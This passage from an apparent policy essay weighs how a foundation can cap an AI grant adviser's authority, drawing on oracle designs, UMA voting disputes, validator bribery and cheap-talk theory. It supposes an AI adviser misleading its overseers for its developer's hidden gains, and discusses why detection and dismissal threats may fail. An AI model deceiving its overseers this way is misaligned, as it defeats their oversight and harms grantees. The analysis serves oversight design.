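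The second premise is too strong, because some bound always exists. Suppose the developer is worth $500 million and the foundation is confident that no ranking could more than double this. The gain is then at most $500 million, but that is 13 times the $38 million in future fees that dismissal would cost the developer. Lowering the stake doesn't lower this bound, since one small grant might double the company's value. Whether the foundation can find a bound low enough to be useful depends on how large outside gains are in practice.

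### Paying people to report the truth

The closest tested case comes from blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers. A program on a blockchain can hold bets on an election and pay the winners automatically, but it has no direct access to the election result. An *oracle* supplies the result, often by paying people to report it. Like the foundation's adviser, those people may profit from a false report.

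Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, work out when honest reporting pays. Reporters hold tokens that entitle them to a share of future fees, and the answer with the most tokens behind it wins. Before the next question, the people who pay for the reports exclude every token that its owner used to lie. A false answer needs at least half of the tokens, so honesty pays as long as

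total benefit of a false report < ½ × total value the tokens would lose if excluded.

The left-hand side includes everything that any reporter would gain, in any currency, including from side bets with third parties. Suppose the tokens are worth $100 million and excluded tokens are worth nothing, so that the limit is $50 million. A betting platform with $30 million of bets is below that limit. But if the reporters could win another $25 million from bets on the same election that were placed elsewhere, and that the platform has no record of, a false report would bring them $55 million and lying would be profitable.

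Outside bets add to the temptation, but they pay the reporters no fees and so add nothing to what they would lose. Williams and Peterson call this the "parasite problem". They conjecture that no public oracle can solve it, whether one company runs it or thousands of strangers do.

The tokens are valuable because of future fees, so the condition also implies a minimum fee. If the platform runs n questions a year, with the same amount bet on each, and investors want a yearly return of Y on the tokens, the fee must exceed 2Y/n of the money bet. This minimum is 5% for monthly questions and a 30% return, and about 1% for weekly questions and a 25% return.

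The foundation can do the same calculation. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a yearly return of about 5.3%, and a single adviser doesn't need half the votes, so the fee must be at least 5.3% of what the adviser could gain from a year's grants. To deter a gain of $25 on the dollar, as with the start-up, the foundation would have to pay $1.32 in fees for every dollar it gave away, even if it always learned the truth after a year. It now pays one cent.

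Oracles are the easier case in one respect, because Williams and Peterson deal only with facts that anyone can quickly look up. Everyone soon learns who lied, whereas the foundation may never learn whether its adviser did.

### Adding a margin for what nobody can see

One answer to the critic is to estimate the visible gain and add a generous margin. Augur, a platform for betting on future events, did this. In *Augur*, the platform's white paper, Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019) accept that the amount of outside betting is "unknowable", because people can make any number of private bets on the same result. They conclude that nobody can be objectively certain that an oracle is safe from people who would lie for profit.

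Peterson and colleagues then assume that outside bets total at most half the bets registered on Augur. With $10 million registered, an attacker could win at most $15 million. The attacker would have to sacrifice half of all the tokens, so the tokens need to be worth at least $30 million, or three times the registered bets. They raised the target to five times, mainly to allow for sudden growth in betting.

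At five times the $10 million of registered bets, the tokens are worth $50 million and a false report costs $25 million. That leaves room for $15 million of outside bets, or one and a half times the registered amount. The same margin also has to cover sudden growth in registered bets. If they grow by two thirds, to about $16.7 million, the room for outside bets shrinks to $8.3 million. Augur raises its fees when the tokens are worth too little, but it adjusts them only once a week and only in response to registered bets.

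There is a decent case for adding a margin. Engineers build bridges to carry several times the expected load because they can't predict every lorry. Peterson and colleagues also reported seeing no significant outside betting on Augur's results. A margin works well when the hidden part of the gain tends to stay in proportion to the visible part.

For the foundation, the visible gain might be the 30 cents on the dollar from software sales, which gave a cap of $6.7 million a year. A fivefold margin lowers the cap to $1.3 million, or six average grants, and protects the foundation as long as hidden gains are no more than four times the visible ones. This margin would probably cover training courses and support contracts, which grow with software sales. It wouldn't cover the start-up, which pays 83 times as much per dollar as the software, and the foundation couldn't tell from its sales records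 that it needed a margin that large.

An oracle's designer can also make lying more expensive. In January 2026 Augur announced a new design that forces an attacker to buy control twice. According to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, the project's white paper puts the cost of an attack at about 134% of the total value of the tokens, up from about 92%. These are the project's own figures, and it had not yet held its planned test. Even if they are right, they cover only the cost of lying, and the gain is still unknown.

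### Judges with money on the result

Polymarket, a much larger betting platform, takes its disputes to an oracle called UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the procedure. Anyone can propose a result by putting up a deposit, and it stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. If somebody does, the holders of UMA's tokens vote. The designers intended that buying enough tokens to control the vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it.

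In March 2025 Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. Malwa (2025) reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and that the bet paid out as "yes" although there was no official agreement. Many users suspected a large token holder of swinging the vote. Polymarket said the market had closed too soon but refused refunds. Malwa gives no proof that the vote was swung and no figure for what the suspected holder might have won.

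Someone trying to manipulate a result might not need to buy a majority of the votes, because a few people already hold most of them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result. It also explains that honest voters might go along with a false result because the system rewards them for agreeing with the majority. A voter who sees large holders backing the wrong answer may lose money by voting for the right one.

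In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of a year of UMA votes, available as Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. The reporters linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the result. No rule forbids this. In most disputes, the ten largest accounts cast more than half of the votes.

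These findings show that the opportunity was common, but not how often anyone used it. A single voter with a small holding can't swing a result. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money. Polymarket said only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) classified 3,323 past votes and found that about 54% ended in a decision that the proposed answer had come too early, which can happen without any attempt to cheat.

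One voter, who admitted betting on disputes he helped to decide, defended the practice to the Journal. He said voters with nothing at stake spent five minutes at most on a case, while those who had bet on it did the research. The foundation may face a similar choice, since the developers who know most about crop science could well have a sister company that sells seed.

The sums have also grown. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as permanent peace. That market was almost 50 times the size of the Ukrainian one. A deterrent that was adequate in 2025 could easily be too small a year later, even though nothing about the voters had changed.

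Another Polymarket case shows how someone who watches only a decision can completely miss the gain from it. Some of the platform's contracts pay out according to the price of Bitcoin at a particular moment. Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine* summarises a study by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University, who found unusually large orders on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before payment, followed by quick price reversals. In the periods they classed as probably manipulated, 821 Polymarket accounts gained $8.2 million. The study didn't prove intent, or that the same people placed the orders and the bets. But if they did, someone watching only Binance would have seen their odd, unprofitable purchases and not their gains on Polymarket.

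Polymarket responded by averaging the price over 30 or 60 seconds, so that anyone distorting the price has to sustain the distortion for longer. It could do this without knowing how much anyone stood to gain. The foundation's random audits work in the same way, by making deception riskier however much there is to gain from it.

The evidence from oracles supports a modest form of the second premise. Outside gains are common and sometimes large compared with the visible stake. The Journal could find some of them because blockchains publish every vote and many of the bets. The foundation has no such record of who profits from its grants.

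### When everyone shares the punishment

Even if the gain is counted correctly, the punishment must fall on the right people. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) examines blockchains whose users rely on *validators*, people who deposit money and confirm transactions. It shows that the threat of a successful attack making everyone's deposits worthless may deter no validators, although many people believe it keeps them from cheating.

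Suppose 300 validators have each deposited $1 million, an honest validator earns $50,000, and an attack needs 100 validators. An attacker offers each validator $60,000 if the attack fails and $1,000 if it succeeds.

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Validator refuses the bribe | $1,050,000 | $0 |
| Validator takes the bribe | $1,060,000 | $1,000 |

A validator does better by taking the bribe whether or not the attack succeeds. One validator's refusal hardly affects the outcome, and if the attack succeeds, honest validators lose their deposits too. The attacker can therefore destroy $300 million of deposits by paying 100 people $1,000 each. If the system confiscates only the cheaters' deposits, each bribe has to exceed $1 million, and the attack costs at least $100 million.

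The foundation's threat has the same weakness if the person who tilts the ranking isn't the one who loses the contract. A dismissal costs the developer's shareholders $38 million but might cost an engineer there nothing. A seed company that wanted a better ranking could pay that engineer $100,000. The relationship value deters an employee only to the extent that the employee shares in it.

If a foundation used five developers and would give up AI advice altogether after a scandal, it would create the same problem among them, because each would lose its contract whether or not it had lied. The foundation would do better to dismiss only the guilty developer, but it would have to know which one lied. Blockchain software can often prove that a particular validator cheated, because the validator signed two conflicting records, but a misleading judgment about a malaria project leaves no such proof.

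### Asking those at risk to declare it

Deb and colleagues also propose a way to learn how much protection a system needs. The people with money at risk usually know their own exposure, so STAKESURE lets them buy cover. If validators cheat, their deposits are confiscated and used to compensate the buyers. An exchange that expects to pay out $40 million before its transactions become irreversible would buy $40 million of cover. Buying too little leaves it unprotected and buying too much wastes the premium, so the amount it buys is a fairly reliable sign of how much it has at risk.

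Cover cannot exceed the deposits that cheats would lose. With $300 million deposited, the cover is at most $100 million. Once users have bought it all, anyone else has to wait or do less business. The deposits in effect cap how much people stake on the validators' honesty, and nobody has to estimate the total exposure from outside.

This works only for people who buy cover. Some small users won't, so the system destroys part of the confiscated money instead of paying it out. An attacker who has secretly bought cover can't recover the destroyed part, and if that part is larger than what the attacker could take from uninsured users, those users aren't worth attacking. The designer still has to guess how much to destroy, because uninsured users haven't told anyone how much they have at risk, but the unknown gain is now smaller.

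The simplest version for the foundation is to ask every applicant whether it competes with the developer, buys from it or shares an investor with it. The rival with the free product would say yes. That answer would be enough for the foundation to keep the decision away from the adviser, without estimating the $20 million.

The method is less useful for setting the size of the cap. When validators steal a payment, the thief gains about what the victim loses. But the rival's own loss here is a $1 million grant, which is a poor guide to the developer's gain. The farmers who would have used a better seed don't know they have lost anything. Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate if declaring a conflict gets them a full reading by the staff. A premium would discourage that, but many charities couldn't afford it.

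### Limiting the loss and leaving the gain unknown

Insurers accept risks with little past data by limiting what they can lose. An insurer that covers a developer against claims for bad advice can cap what it pays in a year, exclude kinds of advice whose losses it can't estimate, and make the client bear the first part of every loss. It can do all this without knowing what anyone would gain from misleading advice. If many of its clients use the same AI model, it can add up their limits and stop selling cover when the total becomes too large.

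Some would say the foundation should do the same and use only loss caps, which require only an estimate of its own losses and hold whatever the adviser's motive. Deb and colleagues similarly point out that when attackers act out of malice, a system that makes attacks unprofitable may still leave honest users with losses. But a low cap gives up most of the benefit a good AI could bring, as in Fudenberg and Liang's hospital.

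Insurance would not fully protect the foundation, though. If it has $5 million of insurance and loses $12 million, it must still bear the other $7 million. An insurer also pays only for losses that the client can prove, and the foundation can never prove that an unfunded project would have succeeded.

A loss cap also leaves the adviser free to mislead the foundation within the limit. A private foundation might accept those losses, but a public body that gave 20 contracts a year to its adviser's friends would probably face an inquiry, even if it could easily spare the money.

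Others would keep certain decisions away from the adviser altogether, above all final rejections, for which the deterrence cap is zero because nobody ever finds out whether the advice was honest. Nobody checks the staff's rejections either, and programme officers have friends and prejudices of their own. But a programme officer who dislikes one applicant affects a few decisions, while an adviser can lean the same way in all 1,000. The staff are also unlikely to own shares in the company whose rival they are judging. These differences are a reason to take particular decisions away from the adviser, even though the staff may not always be honest.

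### Whether the AI system cares about the contract

Even if the foundation learned the exact gain, a deterrence cap could still fail, because the AI system produces the ranking but the developer loses the contract.

The developer's wish to keep the contract affects the system only through what the developer does to it. A worried developer can test the system, retrain it or withhold information about its own shareholdings. But if the foundation can't tell whether a ranking is honest, the developer may not be able to either. It might train the system on whether customers renew their contracts, which would favour rankings customers like, including misleading ones that go undetected.

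Time weakens the link further. If the developer replaces the system every year or two, and a bad crop-breeding grant takes ten years to come to light, the system that recommended it will be long out of use. The discount factor of 0.95 describes a company that expects to collect fees for decades, and it may have nothing to do with the system's behaviour. A system that gives no weight to later fees has a discount factor of zero and would turn down no gain, however small.

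The language model in the Confidence Game did respond to the value of future work, which is some evidence on the other side. But its next fee was only one round away, while the foundation's adviser might not lose its contract for ten years.

This doubt limits how confident the foundation can be in any deterrence cap. If the foundation thinks there is a 30% chance that the system's behaviour doesn't depend on the contract, even a perfect estimate of the gain can't make it more than 70% sure that the threat is working. The system may still be honest because of its training, but then the foundation is relying on the training, and the cap only limits the loss.

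### Whether the foundation would carry out its threat

The $38 million also depends on the assumption that the foundation would permanently dismiss a dishonest adviser. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study this kind of threat in a model where an adviser and a decision-maker meet repeatedly. In standard theory, the decision-maker can obtain full honesty by threatening never to listen again after a lie. But once the adviser has lied, both would be better off forgetting the lie and returning to honest advice. If they can renegotiate, the threat is not credible, and the adviser knows this from the start.

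Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that, under fairly mild conditions, threats that survive such a conversation can't secure perfect or nearly perfect advice for the decision-maker. Hidden gains are not the reason. Their main model is about as favourable to an overseer as a model can be, since each side sees exactly what the other did after every round and both care a great deal about the future.

In one of their examples, a salesperson always wants a sale and a customer wants only good products. Two thirds of the products are poor, so without advice the customer never buys and makes the right choice two thirds of the time. With honest advice, the customer would always be right. Credible threats can raise the share of right choices to just under five sixths at most.

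To get there, the customer has to buy just over a quarter of the products that the salesperson admits are poor. The salesperson then makes a sale about half the time instead of a third, and so has more to lose. After a lie, the customer punishes the salesperson by ignoring about half of the recommendations to buy. The customer also stops buying poor products during the punishment, so they do no worse than in normal times and have no reason to end it early.

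For the foundation, such a compromise could mean paying well above the market rate for honest rankings, or knowingly funding a few of the developer's weaker customers. Either would be hard to explain to donors. Without a compromise, the foundation should work out what it would really do after a scandal. If it would take the developer back after one year, the developer risks only $1.9 million. If it would wait five years, the developer risks $8.6 million. If it would keep the adviser but halve the contract, the developer would have half as much to lose the next time. The *SoK* survey describes a similar spiral in oracles, where a successful attack lowers the token price and makes the next attack cheaper.

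A threat to dismiss an adviser is more credible when a second adviser is available. In October 2026 Polymarket began testing a system that can take results from UMA, another oracle called Chainlink, or other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). A platform that can switch oracles has less reason to tolerate a bad one. The foundation could likewise keep a second developer under contract and have its staff rank one programme by hand each year, so they don't forget how.

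The foundation could also choose a punishment it can impose without any sacrifice. Kivinen and Kuzmics give an example in which such a punishment makes full honesty possible again. Forfeiting a deposit would qualify, because the foundation would be happy to keep the money. Suppose the developer deposits $10 million, earns the interest on it, and forfeits it if the foundation discovers a deception. With a one in five chance of discovery after ten years, the deposit adds only about $1.2 million to the deterrent against a single deception, and it adds nothing when discovery is impossible.

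### Choosing a cap by type of effect

The table below collects the foundation's figures. The deterrence caps assume that the AI system responds to the threat and that the foundation would carry it out. If the foundation doubts either assumption, it should ignore those caps. The loss caps assume that the foundation can afford to lose $4 million before the first results come in.

| Effect of the advice | Example | Deterrence cap | Loss cap | Who decides |
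|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known within a year, gain no larger than the grant | Bed nets from a charity the developer secretly controls | $38 million | $4 million | The adviser, up to $4 million |
| Certain to become known, but only after ten years; gain no larger than the grant | Crop breeding | $3.0 million a year | $400,000 a year | The adviser, up to $400,000 a year |
| Spread thinly, discovered one time in five after ten years | Higher ranks for the developer's software customers | $6.7 million a year, or $1.3 million with a fivefold margin | $400,000 a year | The adviser, up to $400,000 a year, with regular paired tests |
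| Gain arises elsewhere and has no known limit | Start-ups in which the developer may hold shares | None that the foundation can rely on | $4 million or $400,000 a year, depending on the delay | The staff, unless the foundation can accept being misled |
| Never observed | Final rejection of a rival's application | Zero | None, unless somebody can value the lost project | The staff |
| Harm far larger than the grant, with no way to undo it | Release of an imported beetle | Depends on the gain | Less than one grant | The staff |

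In the first three rows the loss cap is lower than the deterrence cap, so the foundation could double its estimate of the gain without changing what the adviser may decide. In the second row, for example, the deterrence cap would fall from $3.0 million to $1.5 million, still well above the loss cap of $400,000. The unknown gain matters most in the fourth row. There the foundation can either do the work itself or accept that it may be misled, and more research into the developer's finances will help only if it establishes a limit on the gain that the foundation can trust.

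Many grants belong in more than one row. The crop-breeding programme moves from the second row to the fourth if shares in the developer's sister company could rise on the day of the grant. The foundation should follow the stricter row in such cases, and also when it can't tell which row applies.
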